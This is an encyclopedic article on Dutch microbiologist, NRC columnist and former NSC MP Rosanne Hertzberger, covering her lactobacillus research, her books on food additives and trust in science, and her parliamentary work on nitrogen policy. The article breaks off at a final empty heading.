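# Rosanne Hertzberger: microbiologist, NRC columnist and former member of the Dutch parliament

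## Training and research in microbiology

Rosanne Hertzberger, born in Rotterdam in 1984, is a Dutch microbiologist, newspaper columnist and former member of parliament. She wrote a column for NRC, a national daily newspaper formerly called NRC Handelsblad, from 2009 to 2023 and was writing for it again in 2026. In 2023 she won a seat in the House of Representatives, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, as a candidate of New Social Contract (NSC), a party Pieter Omtzigt had founded that year. She has researched lactic acid bacteria, which turn sugar into lactic acid and live in fermented foods and on the linings of the human mouth, gut and vagina.

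### A doctorate on bacteria and oxygen

Hertzberger studied Life Science and Technology at Leiden University and Delft University of Technology, and in 2007 did an internship at Nestlé's research centre near Lausanne, Switzerland. She was already a columnist when she did her doctoral research at the University of Amsterdam, and Joost Schmets's 2013 profile, *Het lab, de krant en de beurs*, describes her as combining laboratory and newspaper work. The university awarded her the doctorate on 4 July 2014 for her thesis, *Encounters with oxygen*. It examines how oxygen and carbon dioxide affect the growth and survival of *Lactobacillus johnsonii*, a bacterium that food companies use as a probiotic (a live microbe taken for its health benefits).

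The strain she used, NCC 533, came from Nestlé's collection and cannot make vitamins, fatty acids or most amino acids. To grow without oxygen, it also needs carbon dioxide and acetate, a two-carbon compound. When oxygen is present, the bacterium produces hydrogen peroxide, which slows its growth and eventually stops it. Yet Hertzberger, Pridmore and colleagues (2013) noticed in *Oxygen Relieves the CO2 and Acetate Dependency of Lactobacillus johnsonii NCC 533* that more cells stayed alive with oxygen than without it, and set out to explain why.

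They grew the bacteria in stirred vessels, bubbled a known gas mixture through the liquid, and cut off the carbon dioxide after three hours. Without oxygen, growth stalled and cells began to die within an hour, whereas with oxygen the culture kept growing until its own hydrogen peroxide stopped it. Colonies on solid plates gave a less clear result. When deprived of carbon dioxide, they stalled after seven hours with or without oxygen, although fewer cells died in air. Acetate showed a similar pattern. When both oxygen and acetate were absent, the bacteria did not grow, but a hundredth of the usual dose of acetate restored normal growth. With oxygen, they grew without acetate, though more slowly.

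The team found a possible explanation in the genome. Many bacteria obtain carbon dioxide and two-carbon building blocks by breaking down pyruvate, a product of sugar metabolism, with either of two common enzymes. NCC 533 has no working version of either. It does have a third enzyme, pyruvate oxidase, which can supply both carbon dioxide and acetate but needs oxygen to work. The team therefore built a mutant without the gene for pyruvate oxidase. This mutant still needed acetate or carbon dioxide when oxygen was present, which is good evidence that the enzyme was responsible.

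The source of the hydrogen peroxide was still unclear, since removing the genes that microbiologists usually suspected, including the one for pyruvate oxidase, did not change how much was produced. *H(2)O(2) production in species of the Lactobacillus acidophilus group* (2014), listed among Hertzberger's publications on the research repository figshare, describes the purification of a previously unknown enzyme, a flavin reductase encoded by two nearly identical genes. Deleting both genes cut hydrogen peroxide production fortyfold, and only putting both back restored it.

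A 2018 study, *Adaptation to Aerobic Environment of Lactobacillus johnsonii/gasseri Strains*, describes the 2013 work as the first evaluation of how NCC 533 responds to oxidative conditions. It also shows that one strain may not represent its species, since some of the strains tested consumed oxygen and grew best in air, others tolerated oxygen without using it, and others could not grow in it. Hertzberger later reported, with Ashish Singh and Ulla Knaus of University College Dublin, that hydrogen peroxide from lactobacilli helps the gut lining heal during colitis, an inflammation of the large intestine. Science Trends' *Restoring Gut Health* summarises this work for a general audience.

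She was also a postdoctoral researcher in molecular microbiology at Washington University in St. Louis, according to *Rosanne Hertzberger*, an undated profile from the speakers' bureau The Next Speaker. At Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, she then studied a relative of *L. johnsonii* that lives in the vagina.

### *Lactobacillus crispatus* and its food

The vaginal microbiome is the community of microbes living in the vagina. A single species of *Lactobacillus* often dominates it, and this low diversity tends to be a good sign, whereas in the gut a wide variety of bacteria is usually better. In *Genetic Elements Orchestrating Lactobacillus crispatus Glycogen Metabolism in the Vagina*, Hertzberger, May and colleagues (2022) summarise evidence that women whose vaginal microbiome consists largely of one such species, *L. crispatus*, have a lower risk of vaginal infections and sexually transmitted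 diseases. Studies have also linked the species to lower rates of preterm birth and persistent human papillomavirus infection.

These are correlations, and they do not hold equally well for everyone. *Bacterial amylases enable glycogen degradation by the vaginal microbiome* (Jenkins, Woolston and colleagues, 2023) points out that mixed communities with few lactobacilli are especially common among healthy Hispanic and Black women. The paper argues that listing the species present is not enough to predict health, and that researchers need to find out what the bacteria do.

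Much of what *L. crispatus* does depends on glycogen, a branched chain of glucose units that cells in the vaginal lining store and release when they break open. Bacteria ferment the glucose into lactic acid, which keeps many other microbes from growing. But glycogen is too large for a bacterium to take in whole, so an enzyme outside the cell must first cut it into shorter pieces. Until 2019 nobody had shown that *L. crispatus* could do this itself. Some researchers thought it lived on pieces that human enzymes or other bacteria had already cut.

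In *Comparative genomics of human Lactobacillus crispatus isolates reveals genes for glycosylation*, Van der Veer, Hertzberger and colleagues (2019) investigated why *L. crispatus* dominates in some women and survives only in small numbers in others, and whether the two groups carry different strains. Hertzberger is the second of the paper's eleven authors. The researchers used 40 swabs that nurses had taken at a clinic for sexually transmitted infections in Amsterdam in the summer of 2012. They spread the samples on an acidic growth medium, picked out small, white, round colonies and identified the species by sequencing a marker gene. This gave them 33 strains, 16 from women with a microbiome dominated by lactobacilli and 17 from women with a mixed one. They obtained usable genomes for 28 of the strains.

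In the laboratory, the two groups produced similar amounts of lactic acid, inhibited the gonorrhoea bacterium about equally and formed almost no biofilm. Their genomes showed one difference, in a gene for an enzyme that attaches sugars to other molecules, possibly on the cell surface. The gene was split into three fragments in 10 of the 16 strains from mixed communities and in 2 of the 12 from communities dominated by lactobacilli. The researchers suggest that the fragments help the strains vary their surface and escape the immune system, but the groups were small and no experiment tested this hypothesis.

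The evidence on glycogen was stronger. The team tested 25 strains, each with glycogen, glucose or water added to the same medium. Eighteen grew well on glycogen, six grew weakly or after a long delay, and one did not grow. The researchers then searched the genomes for genes resembling those for known glycogen-cutting enzymes and found one for a pullulanase, which cuts glycogen at its branching points. The seven strains that grew poorly or not at all were all missing a piece near the start of this protein, while the eighteen that grew well had that piece intact.

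The position of the damage matters because the first stretch of such a protein is usually a signal sequence, which the cell's export machinery recognises in order to move the protein outside. A bacterium with a damaged signal sequence may still make a working enzyme, but the enzyme stays inside the cell while the glycogen is outside. This would also explain why most of the affected strains still grew slowly, since cells that died and burst would release their enzyme into the medium.

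Hertzberger presented the finding again with her colleagues Eising and Kort in a conference abstract, published in the proceedings *Project Earthrise* (Prescott, Wegienka et al., 2021). They reported that 13 of 19 strains could use glycogen and that the other six all carried a deletion.

Such a close match is persuasive, but it is still only a correlation. About two thirds of the genes in any one of these strains occur in all 28, so strains that differ in their pullulanase also differ in many other ways. Researchers had to study the enzyme itself to find out whether it caused the difference.

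### From correlation to mechanism

Hertzberger is the first author of the 2022 paper. She and her colleagues compared two strains from the Amsterdam collection, one with an intact gene and one with a defective copy. They offered both strains eleven carbohydrates, and only glycogen produced a clear difference, so the defect did not weaken the bacterium in general. On glycogen, the intact strain acidified its medium to a pH of 3.9, about as acidic as a healthy vagina, while the defective strain got no lower than 5.5.

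If the signal sequence works as the 2019 paper proposed, the defective strain should have none of the enzyme on the outside of its cells. Hertzberger and colleagues stripped the outer protein layer from both strains with a concentrated salt solution and measured its contents by mass spectrometry. The intact strain had about 90 times as much of the enzyme on its surface as the defective strain, by far the largest difference among the surface proteins they detected. The small amount on the defective strain may have leaked from burst cells.

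The paper describes a second way *L. crispatus* can end up without the enzyme. The researchers tested enzyme activity by mixing bacteria with starch, which resembles glycogen and can be stained with iodine, and measuring how much was left a day later. Intact bacteria broke down the starch if they had grown on glycogen or on galactose, a sugar they prefer less than glucose, but not if they had grown on glucose or on short chains of two or three glucose units. The bacterium evidently stops making the enzyme when easier food is available, as many bacteria do with enzymes they do not need. So a healthy gene does not guarantee that the enzyme is at work in the body.

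To check whether defective strains were peculiar to one clinic or to the way the laboratory had isolated them, the team examined public DNA sequences from 1,507 vaginal samples, taken from women in North America, Africa and China. In 270 samples they found enough of the *L. crispatus* gene to analyse, and in 62 of those, or 23 per cent, the dominant version was defective. Such strains are evidently common in women's bodies and not a product of the laboratory.

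It is less clear why strains without a working gene persist. Hertzberger and colleagues suggest that a strain may save energy by no longer making the enzyme and living on glycogen that human enzymes or other species have broken down. Findings also conflict on where these strains are more common. Lithgow and colleagues had earlier found the gene missing or broken more often in an African cohort than in European and North American women, but in the 2022 data it was defective in 12 of 102 samples from black women and 19 of 55 from white women. The numbers are small and the samples were pooled from several studies, so neither result settles the question.

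Another group, Jenkins and colleagues, tested the enzyme directly. They took a strain of *L. crispatus* that lacks the enzyme, added the purified enzyme to its medium and saw it grow on glycogen. Supplying this one protein was enough to make up for the defect, which showed that the correlation found in 2019 was causal. They also corrected the enzyme's classification. The 2019 paper had classified it as a type I pullulanase, which cuts only the links at the branching points. The purified enzyme also cuts the links along the straight chains, which makes it an amylopullulanase. Hertzberger and colleagues had already adopted that name in 2022, after an early version of Jenkins's study appeared. At pH 4, a typical acidity for a vagina dominated by lactobacilli, the enzyme kept about a third of its maximum activity.

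Jenkins and colleagues purified five further enzymes from other vaginal bacteria, and each allowed the deficient strain to grow on glycogen. This gives some support to the idea that *L. crispatus* can rely on its neighbours' enzymes, at least in a test tube. Jenkins's team also found both human and bacterial enzymes active in samples of vaginal fluid, but nobody has established how much glycogen each breaks down in the body. In 2026, *Rethinking Vaginal Microbiome Resilience*, by Cagle-White, Carpenter and colleagues, still gave human amylase the central role in turning glycogen into food for lactobacilli. The review adds that oestrogen promotes the build-up of glycogen in the vaginal lining, and that women with more free glycogen tend to have a more acidic vagina, although short-term measurements have not shown glycogen simply rising and falling with oestrogen in the blood.

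### Women as researchers and owners

The Next Speaker describes Hertzberger as a long-standing advocate of open science, which makes research methods, data and results freely available, including to people outside universities, and of citizen science, in which members of the public take part in the research. The best documented example is the project "From women for women". Illidge, Kort and Hertzberger (2024) write in *‘From women for women’* that it aimed to collect strains of *L. crispatus* for a probiotic that women could buy without a prescription. Companies were already developing such products, but through the usual pharmaceutical route of patents, venture capital and sale through doctors. The three researchers doubted that this route suited a bacterium that many women carry naturally and that would probably be better at preventing complaints than at curing them.

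Forty-eight women took part in practical sessions in Amsterdam, Breda and Eindhoven. They took their own swabs, looked at the bacteria under a microscope and spread them on plates. A few days later they came back to pick out the colonies that looked like *L. crispatus* and check them with a simple DNA test. The test runs at a constant 65 °C and copies a piece of DNA specific to the species. The copying releases acid, which turns a dye from red to yellow within half an hour. Lactic acid from the bacteria could also turn the dye yellow, so participants first had to dilute their samples. The researchers compared the test with a standard laboratory method on 134 colonies, and the two agreed on all 61 that were positive.

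Twenty-two of the 48 women isolated their own strain, which shows that people without laboratory training can do this work under guidance. The proportion is weak evidence of how common *L. crispatus* is, because the organisers had recruited largely by word of mouth and had narrowed the age range after struggling to find the bacterium in women over 40. The participants count collectively as authors of the article, and the full protocol is free for anyone to use and adapt.

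The protocol by Illidge and colleagues includes an unusual legal arrangement. Participants keep ownership of their strains and license them to the Crispatus Foundation, with which Hertzberger is affiliated. The foundation may negotiate with companies, but the participants vote on each new licence and can reject it by majority. They receive 20 per cent of any profit, and the rest pays for new research. The method is open access, but a company cannot simply take the bacteria and patent them.

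VU Amsterdam's *Citizen scientists contribute to vaginal health* (2024) reports that by November 2024 the partners had selected several strains, grown them on a large scale with Winclove Probiotics and dried them into a powder. Participants had said which form they would prefer, such as a tampon or a cream. The partners had yet to develop the product itself with Winclove and Yoni, a maker of menstrual products.

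## The NRC column and two books, 2009 to 2023

### A column that looked for arguments

As a student, Hertzberger wrote short pieces for *Mare*, Leiden University's weekly newspaper. She told Schmets in 2013 that after leaving Leiden she had sent unsolicited applications to the large national media, and that NRC took her on because it liked her trial articles. From 2009 she wrote for nrc.next, a sister paper of NRC Handelsblad, and in 2012 she moved to the main paper's Saturday opinion pages. She wrote a weekly column for many years.

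She chose subjects on which her views were least nuanced, because she found a column more interesting when it caused some friction, as hers often did. A plea for ready meals angered Dutch cooks and food writers, and a critical piece about tattoos drew fierce criticism on internet forums.

Hertzberger also criticized economists who often appeared in the media during the financial crisis. She named Bas Jacobs, Sweder van Wijnbergen and Ewald Engelen, and objected to how certain they sounded. As she told it, the public had barely begun to discuss how to make spending cuts fairly when a few economists told everyone else to be quiet, because they had studied the matter and knew best. She thought people without such expertise should be able to join in. Her complaint is strongest on fairness, since economics can show who would lose from a cut but not who ought to. Expertise matters more on factual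 questions, such as how a cut would affect employment.

Hertzberger also wanted to write a series for the paper about the science companies put into everyday products. Her examples included washing powder, which thanks to bacteria now cleans at 40 °C instead of 100 °C, and the KitKat, whose technology she considered equal to the iPhone's. The KitKat appeared again four years later in her first book.

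Hertzberger long assumed that her column had little influence. By 2013 she had noticed that politicians and policymakers were reading it, and she told Schmets that this allowed her to put issues on the agenda. In her profile on the House of Representatives' website, she writes that several columns prompted parliamentary questions. She does not name the columns or the questions, so it is hard to judge what they achieved. She adds that the COVID-19 pandemic drew her closer to politics, although she had always thought she did not have what it took to be a member of parliament.

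According to The Next Speaker, Hertzberger also hosted the podcasts *Jortcast* and *Dr. Kelder & Co*, often commented on television, and appeared on *Zomergasten*, a long interview programme from the broadcaster VPRO.

### Food as chemistry

In *Ode aan de e-nummers* ("Ode to E-numbers"), Hertzberger (2017) defends additives, ready meals and preservatives. An E-number is the code for a food additive that the European Union has assessed and permitted. She writes that chemists have worked out which molecules give a food its taste and texture, so manufacturers can add those molecules in pure form. She compares this to doctors giving dying cancer patients purified morphine instead of poppies to smoke. The book also has chapters on bread, artificial fertiliser, crop breeding and the paleo diet, which is meant to copy what people ate in the Stone Age.

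She starts from the idea that all food is chemistry and illustrates it with a banana. She adds to a list by James Kennedy, an Australian chemistry teacher, and prints the fruit's contents like the ingredients on a packet. A banana is 75 per cent water and 12 per cent sugars. The rest includes 18 amino acids, a series of fatty acids and flavour compounds such as 3-methylbutanal. Several of its natural components have an E-number when manufacturers use them as additives. Vitamin C is E300, pectin is E440 and the orange pigment beta-carotene is E160a.

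The list is partly a reply to Michael Pollan, an American food writer who advises against foods with more than five ingredients. Hertzberger points out that a banana counts as a single ingredient, although it contains dozens. It also counts as natural, although people bred it from a small berry from Papua New Guinea into a large seedless hybrid, and now ship it around the world in containers and ripen it with ethene gas on arrival.

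The banana example is a good answer to anyone who fears a substance because of its chemical name or code. It works less well against Pollan, whose rule is a rough way of choosing between packaged products by counting the ingredients a manufacturer adds, not the molecules already in the food. It also cannot show that a particular additive is safe, because safety depends on the substance and how much of it people eat.

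Hertzberger expects people to resist this point because, in her view, food has replaced religion for many in the West. She compares top chefs to prophets, notes that cookbooks are called bibles, and says that reducing a meal to its molecules is treated as blasphemy. The same people who want smartphones and smart televisions, she argues, insist on simple, fresh, home-made food.

### Great-grandmother's kitchen

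Hertzberger also rejects the idea that people used to eat better. Another of Pollan's rules is that your great-grandmother should be able to recognise a meal. Hertzberger replies that food in those days regularly made great-grandmother seriously ill. Vitamin deficiencies still caused pellagra and rickets, and society expected women to stay at home and stir pots for hours. Life expectancy was forty years lower.

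Pellagra and rickets are direct evidence about diet. The life expectancy figure is much weaker evidence, because vaccines, antibiotics and clean water also lengthened lives and Hertzberger does not estimate how much of the gain came from food.

More specifically, she prefers modern production because factories can run more processes in sealed, sterile conditions, check quality better and trace food's origins more precisely. This lowers the risk of large-scale food poisoning and makes products keep longer. She adds that automation makes food cheaper and spares people dull, badly paid work such as decorating chocolates by hand. Machines now do that job around the clock and copy the small imperfections of handwork so that the chocolates look less mechanical.

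### The technology in a pot of yoghurt

Hertzberger also complains that companies hide useful technology behind images of craft, as with those imitation flaws. She saw some of this technology as an intern at Nestlé, where researchers were adjusting emulsions (fine mixtures of fat and water) to make low-fat ice cream that still felt creamy. Others were preparing the European relaunch of the KitKat. She had always taken "now even tastier" on a wrapper for pure marketing, but found that people had spent several years adjusting every step of production. Heineken, she writes, controls even the dimensions of its brewing tanks, because they affect the carbon dioxide pressure, which alters the yeast's metabolism and so the beer's taste.

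Her most detailed example, from her own field, is yoghurt, which is made by two bacteria, *Streptococcus thermophilus* and *Lactobacillus delbrueckii*. Alone, the first makes yoghurt with little flavour, and the second cannot make yoghurt. When they grow together, the streptococci supply formic acid, folic acid and fatty acids, which the lactobacilli cannot make from milk, and the lactobacilli cut milk proteins into pieces that the streptococci can use. The bacteria split lactose, the sugar in milk, into glucose and galactose. From these they make lactic acid, which turns the milk sour, and exopolysaccharides, long chains of sugars that give yoghurt its texture.

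To make a milder yoghurt, microbiologists at the companies that supply these cultures look for natural mutants of *L. delbrueckii* that consume galactose but not glucose. Such mutants are hard to select because turning sugar into acid is central to how the bacterium lives. They produce less acid and leave more sugar behind. Combined with a streptococcus that makes plenty of exopolysaccharide, they yield a mild, creamy yoghurt despite its low fat content and lack of added sugar.

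Hertzberger's idea of technology in food therefore includes more than additives. In the yoghurt example, the technology is detailed knowledge of a biological process, which lets a producer change the product by choosing different bacteria. Because this change comes from the bacteria rather than an additive, the yoghurt is not evidence about whether E-numbers are safe. It has no added sugar, but it is not necessarily low in sugar, since the mutant bacteria leave behind milk sugar that ordinary cultures would have turned into acid.

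Companies rarely advertise this kind of work. The dairy company Zuivelhoeve sells "Boer'n Yoghurt" (farmers' yoghurt) and writes on its website about the extraordinary craft in every tub. In 2014 the yoghurt maker Chobani claimed on the packaging of a low-calorie product that nature, "not scientists", had got it to 100 calories. The supermarket chain Albert Heijn makes cheerful films of a grower among his iceberg lettuces, without mentioning the seed company laboratories that developed them. According to Hertzberger, companies do this because any hint of modern chemistry spoils customers' appetite.

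She also doubts that people can taste the craft they pay for. She cites a 2014 video in which pranksters cut up McDonald's chicken nuggets and hamburgers, served them on a silver dish at a delicatessen fair and presented them as a new organic concept. Visitors said the food was much better than McDonald's. She also cites Charles Spence, who found that the same crisps tasted fresh or stale depending on the sound tasters heard through headphones, and Frédéric Brochet of the University of Bordeaux, who gave 54 wine students a white wine dyed red. None of the students recognised it as white.

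Such experiments are good evidence that appearance and expectation change what people taste, but not that factory food and handmade food taste the same. Showing that would require a blind tasting of both.

### From fear to obesity and climate change

In the book's foreword, Hertzberger concludes more broadly that fear of food technology is unjustified and counterproductive in the fight against obesity and climate change. She treats food as an engineering problem. Ten billion people will need to live long lives without malnutrition, diet-related illness or large-scale environmental disasters, and she thinks the technology of great-grandmother's time cannot achieve that.

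Her argument about obesity depends on products that stay appealing with fewer calories, such as lower-fat mayonnaise, crunchy muesli with less sugar and sweets made with sweeteners. Companies have less reason to make these if shoppers refuse anything that seems artificial. In *Long Live E-Numbers (Or Not?)*, Polman reports two more of Hertzberger's arguments. The first is that ready meals, such as a supermarket's steamed vegetables, contain more fibre and vegetables and less fat than what an average cook makes at home, although she concedes that they contain more salt. The second is that manufacturers who drop flavour enhancers may replace them with salt, which makes the product less healthy.

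Lighter products help only if people eat them instead of richer ones and don't make up the calories elsewhere. Food companies also use the same expertise to make fattening products more attractive. Hertzberger herself describes years of skilled research into making the KitKat, a cheap chocolate bar, tastier, and it is hard to see how that helps against obesity.

Polman reports Hertzberger's environmental argument that people would waste much more food without additives. That is plausible for preservatives, which make food last longer, but much less so for colourings, which mainly change how a product looks. Hertzberger also thinks it is inefficient for every household to boil its own potatoes when industry could cook them centrally. A factory may well use less energy to cook each potato, but it would also have to package, cool and transport the potatoes, so the saving is not certain.

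### What the critics accepted

The book drew fierce reactions online, in newspapers, on radio and on television. On the talk show *Pauw*, Hertzberger said that society seemed to have entered a new oral phase, in which the world reached people only through their mouths. Marcus Polman, editor-in-chief of the food website FavorFlav, counted himself and his colleagues among the food enthusiasts she was mocking, but accepted much of what she wrote.

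Polman calls it absurd to advise people never to eat E-numbers, and says that sensitivity to certain additives is real but extremely rare. He is sceptical of Corinne Gouget, a French campaigner whose bestselling guide covers 353 E-numbers. The guide tells readers to avoid 173 of them and rates only 75 as harmless, based on studies that Gouget does not specify. He also describes how public suspicion led manufacturers to adopt "clean labels", which give an additive's name instead of its code. Some manufacturers use yeast extract, which contains the same substance as the flavour enhancer E621, and critics became even more suspicious when they noticed this.

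Polman's main objection is that additives help manufacturers make products more cheaply and pass them off as better than they are. A ready-made pasta dish may contain flavour enhancer instead of mature cheese, an ice cream may contain colouring and sugar instead of fruit, and a soup may taste of meat but have few meatballs in it. This objection holds even if every additive is harmless, because it concerns what customers get for their money. It also fits well with Hertzberger's own complaint that companies use marketing to disguise advanced technology as craft.

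Karin Luiten, a columnist for the newspaper Trouw, writes cookbooks for people who want to cook without packets and sachets. In a 2017 review on her website, Koken met Karin, she agrees that E-numbers are not poisonous and that eating without them is impossible, since even oxygen has one. But she thinks a long list of them is rarely a good sign for taste, which in her view Hertzberger treats as a side issue. One of her examples is a packet mix named after chicken, leek and mushrooms. Hertzberger finds it handy because the packet lists how much of each to buy, but Luiten calls it deceptive because the mix contains none of the three and consists of starch, sugar, salt and flavour enhancers.

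Hertzberger and Luiten had clashed seven years earlier, and had afterwards cooked and eaten together. Luiten found the book enjoyable and instructive, and agreed that people should believe scientists more often than food bloggers. But she said Hertzberger had exaggerated her views by writing that she thinks people should make everything themselves, which Luiten called nonsense. She also thought Hertzberger's constant urge to be contrary suited a column better than a whole book, where it became tiring.

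Both critics accept that E-numbers are broadly safe. As Polman summarises it, Hertzberger's reason is that the substances have been exhaustively tested and that the code exists to tell consumers so. This is a good reason to trust a permitted additive more than a rumour about it, but approval can be withdrawn. When the book appeared, the European Union still permitted the white colouring titanium dioxide (E171). It banned the additive in 2022 because its food safety authority could no longer rule out that the substance damages DNA.

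An additive's approval also doesn't mean that the food containing it is healthy. Polman considers sugar, saturated fat and salt the main causes of illness from industrial food, and sugar the worst of them. A product can therefore contain only safe additives and still be bad for people who eat a lot of it. Hertzberger can accept this and still defend E-numbers, but her wider defence of industrial food requires evidence that the products themselves are good for people.

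### Trust in science

In 2019 Hertzberger published *Het grote niets* ("The Great Nothing"). The Next Speaker translates its subtitle as "Why We Place Too Much Trust in Science". The subtitle is surprising because two years earlier, in *Ode*, she had complained of an attitude hostile to technology and science.

The two positions are compatible up to a point. Much of *Ode* is about whether technology works, and people can often check that without trusting anyone's authority, for example by tasting whether a yoghurt is mild or seeing whether a preserved soup keeps. Someone can welcome such products and still think that scientists have too much say in questions their research cannot settle. Hertzberger expressed both attitudes in her 2013 interview with Schmets, admiring the research behind a chocolate bar and objecting to economists who wanted to close a public debate.

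The safety of additives is harder to fit into this division. Nobody can taste whether a colouring will cause disease in thirty years, so consumers must rely on scientists to test it and regulators to judge the results. In *Ode*, Hertzberger asks readers for the kind of trust on this subject that she calls excessive in the subtitle of *Het grote niets*. A reader who holds both views needs a way to tell which scientific claims deserve trust, such as checking how often other researchers have repeated a result and whether the people who produced it stood to gain.

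## Parliament, the return to NRC and her statements on algorithms and AI

According to her profile on the House of Representatives' website, Hertzberger decided to enter politics after shadowing Pieter Omtzigt, the founder of NSC, for two days. In the election of November 2023 she was seventeenth on the party's list and received 4,613 votes. NSC won 20 of the 150 seats, and she took her seat on 6 December.

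She worked mainly on nitrogen policy, higher education, scientific research and medical ethics, according to The Next Speaker. She also sat on the committee for the parliamentary inquiry that began in February 2024 into the Dutch response to COVID-19. An inquiry is the House's most powerful way to investigate a government, because the committee can question witnesses under oath.

### Governing with the PVV

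Geert Wilders's radical right-wing Party for Freedom (PVV) won the most seats in the election, with 37. NSC formed a coalition with it and two other parties, the conservative-liberal VVD and the farmers' party BBB, and their cabinet took office in July 2024. Later that month Hertzberger wrote on LinkedIn that she felt "great discomfort" about working with the PVV, as NL Times reported in *NSC MP says coalition with far-right PVV causes "great discomfort"* (2024). She said the PVV was still inciting hatred and disrupting debate now that it was in government, and that some of its ministers were still insulting minorities. She warned that people would get used to this.

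She nevertheless defended the coalition. NSC had set strict conditions, including a constitutional framework that all the politicians involved had to work within. Such an agreement can help a party block an unconstitutional law, but it is much harder to enforce against the insults that troubled her.

On 15 November 2024 Nora Achahbar, a junior minister for NSC, resigned. She cited polarising interactions in the weeks around the attacks in Amsterdam on supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Media had reported offensive and possibly racist remarks at a cabinet meeting. Four days later Hertzberger and her colleague Femke Zeedijk left the House. In a statement quoted by the farming news site Agraaf in *Stikstofwoordvoerder Rosanne Hertzberger (NSC) vertrekt uit Tweede Kamer*, Hertzberger said that members of several parties had lost all restraint, in public and behind the scenes,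 and were violating basic norms of decency in how they spoke about colleagues and Dutch citizens. She saw no credible way for this to improve and could no longer support the government. She added that she had known the risks of working with the PVV but had considered it unavoidable given the election result.

Both women gave their seats back to NSC instead of continuing as independents. Hertzberger stayed with the party and became director of its think tank in January 2025.

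She returned to the House on 1 July 2025 without a new vote, because Dutch parties fill vacancies from their candidate lists at the last election. She joined the committee for health, welfare and sport. *Beëdiging van mevrouw Hertzberger*, the official record of her swearing-in, gives no reason for her return, but the PVV had left the cabinet in June, so the coalition she had refused to support no longer existed. Her second term ended on 11 November 2025, after an election in which NSC lost all its seats.

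### Euthanasia, gender care and embryos

In October 2024 Hertzberger proposed research into the rise in euthanasia among people under 30 with mental disorders. She also wanted guidelines for media reports on the subject, because she feared such reports could lead other young people to ask for euthanasia.

Dutch law allows a doctor to end a patient's life only if the suffering is unbearable, has no prospect of improvement and leaves no reasonable alternative. The prospect of improvement is especially hard to judge in young psychiatric patients, who may still recover or respond to an untried treatment. This is a good reason for research, but a rise in cases does not show that doctors are approving requests too easily. More patients may be asking, or more psychiatrists may be willing to consider requests they would once have refused.

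The case for media guidelines relies on a comparison with suicide, where researchers have found that some kinds of coverage lead to imitation. Euthanasia differs in that doctors must assess each request, often over a long period. Coverage could therefore increase requests more than deaths. Guidelines could also discourage patients and families from talking openly about a legal choice.

Hertzberger also called for an investigation into gender-affirming care, which includes puberty blockers and hormones for transgender people. The care's long-term effects matter most for minors, who make decisions that may affect their fertility and physical development. An investigation could establish how patients fare years later. The main risk is that politicians use open questions as a reason to restrict care, since withholding treatment also affects a young person's body and mental health.

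Dutch law lets researchers use embryos left over from fertility treatment but forbids them to create new ones for research. Supporters of a change say scientists need such embryos to test whether new fertility techniques are safe. Opponents object to creating human life in order to use it. NL Times reported that parliament was still divided in September 2025. The Next Speaker lists embryo legislation among Hertzberger's subjects but does not say which side she took.

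### One mol per hectare

Her best-documented work in parliament concerns nitrogen. Nitrogen compounds from manure, traffic and industry drift through the air and settle on heaths and dunes that are naturally poor in nutrients, where they fertilise the soil and grasses crowd out rarer plants. Anyone who wants to build houses, widen a road or expand a farm must therefore calculate how much nitrogen the project will add to Natura 2000 areas, the nature reserves that EU law protects. The official tool, AERIUS Calculator, simulates how emissions spread and gives the result in mol per hectare per year.

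A mol is a fixed number of atoms, and a mol of nitrogen atoms weighs 14 grams. One mol per hectare per year is therefore 14 grams spread over 10,000 square metres, or 1.4 milligrams per square metre. The existing threshold was 0.005 mol, or 0.07 grams per hectare. If a project exceeded it, the applicant had to investigate further and might need a permit.

On 21 December 2023, two weeks after Hertzberger entered the House, *Motie van het lid Holman c.s.* (Holman, Hertzberger and colleagues, 2023) asked the government to raise the threshold 200-fold, to 1 mol. Agraaf credits Hertzberger with the motion, but her NSC colleague Harm Holman formally submitted it and she was the second of five signatories. The motion made the change conditional on a positive opinion from the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation and is also the highest court for such permits, and asked the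 government to take into account that nitrogen emissions had to fall.

They wrote that, according to three reports, the AERIUS model cannot distinguish a result below 1 mol from zero for a single project. Such a result therefore looks more certain than it is. Similarly, a bathroom scale can show roughly what people weigh but not whether they have a letter in their pocket.

The signatories also had a precedent. Since 2021 the government had ignored all nitrogen that lands more than 25 kilometres from a project, because the model is not reliable at greater distances. In April 2023 the Council of State accepted that limit in a case about extending the A15 motorway.

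The House adopted the motion the same day. *Stemmingen moties Landbouw- en natuurbeleid*, the official record of the vote, shows that the four parties that later formed the coalition supported it, along with the Christian parties CDA, ChristenUnie and SGP and the far-right FVD. GroenLinks-PvdA, D66, SP, Volt, DENK and the Party for the Animals voted against.

### What the minister answered

A month later Hertzberger sent twelve written questions to the nature minister, Christianne van der Wal-Zeggelink. Their exchange, *Vragen van het lid Hertzberger (Nieuw Sociaal Contract)* (Hertzberger and Van der Wal-Zeggelink, 2024), contains the best arguments on both sides.

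Hertzberger asked why the government had found a scientific basis for a distance limit but not for a threshold, when both addressed the same weakness in the model. She pointed out that RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment, had called the maximum distance a policy choice. She suggested that if politicians could choose a distance, they could also choose a threshold within the range that the research institute TNO had indicated.

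The minister replied that a model must meet three requirements before officials can use it to attribute nitrogen to a particular project. Its theory must suit the purpose, researchers must have tested its results against measurements, and its uncertainty must be acceptable. TNO had concluded that these requirements made a distance limit necessary and that a limit of 25 kilometres met them. But TNO had found only starting points for a threshold, and no single value, so the motion presented the research as more settled than it was.

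Hertzberger also asked where the Council of State had made the distance limit depend on measures to compensate for the extra nitrogen. Minister Van der Wal-Zeggelink's answer supported her on this point by confirming that the court had not done so.

The minister's main objection was that nitrogen below the threshold still lands on nature. A project that adds 0.9 mol to a hectare of heath would be exempt, but a hundred such projects would add 90 mol. The distance limit carries less of this risk. Almost every place in the Netherlands lies within 25 kilometres of a vulnerable nature area, so a project must still avoid harming nature nearby, which also limits the nitrogen that drifts further away. A higher threshold has no such safeguard. This difference weakens the precedent on which the motion relied.

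The government would then have to reduce emissions elsewhere. According to the minister's answers, an earlier package of livestock farm buyouts, electricity in port for seagoing ships and new engines for inland vessels cost 150 million euros. It was expected to reduce deposition by 3.1 mol per hectare per year, or about 48 million euros per mol. Hertzberger had asked whether climate measures, or a new filter at the Tata Steel plant, could count towards the reduction. The minister said that the official forecasts already included climate measures that were settled policy, so the government could not simply count them again.

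### What became of the threshold

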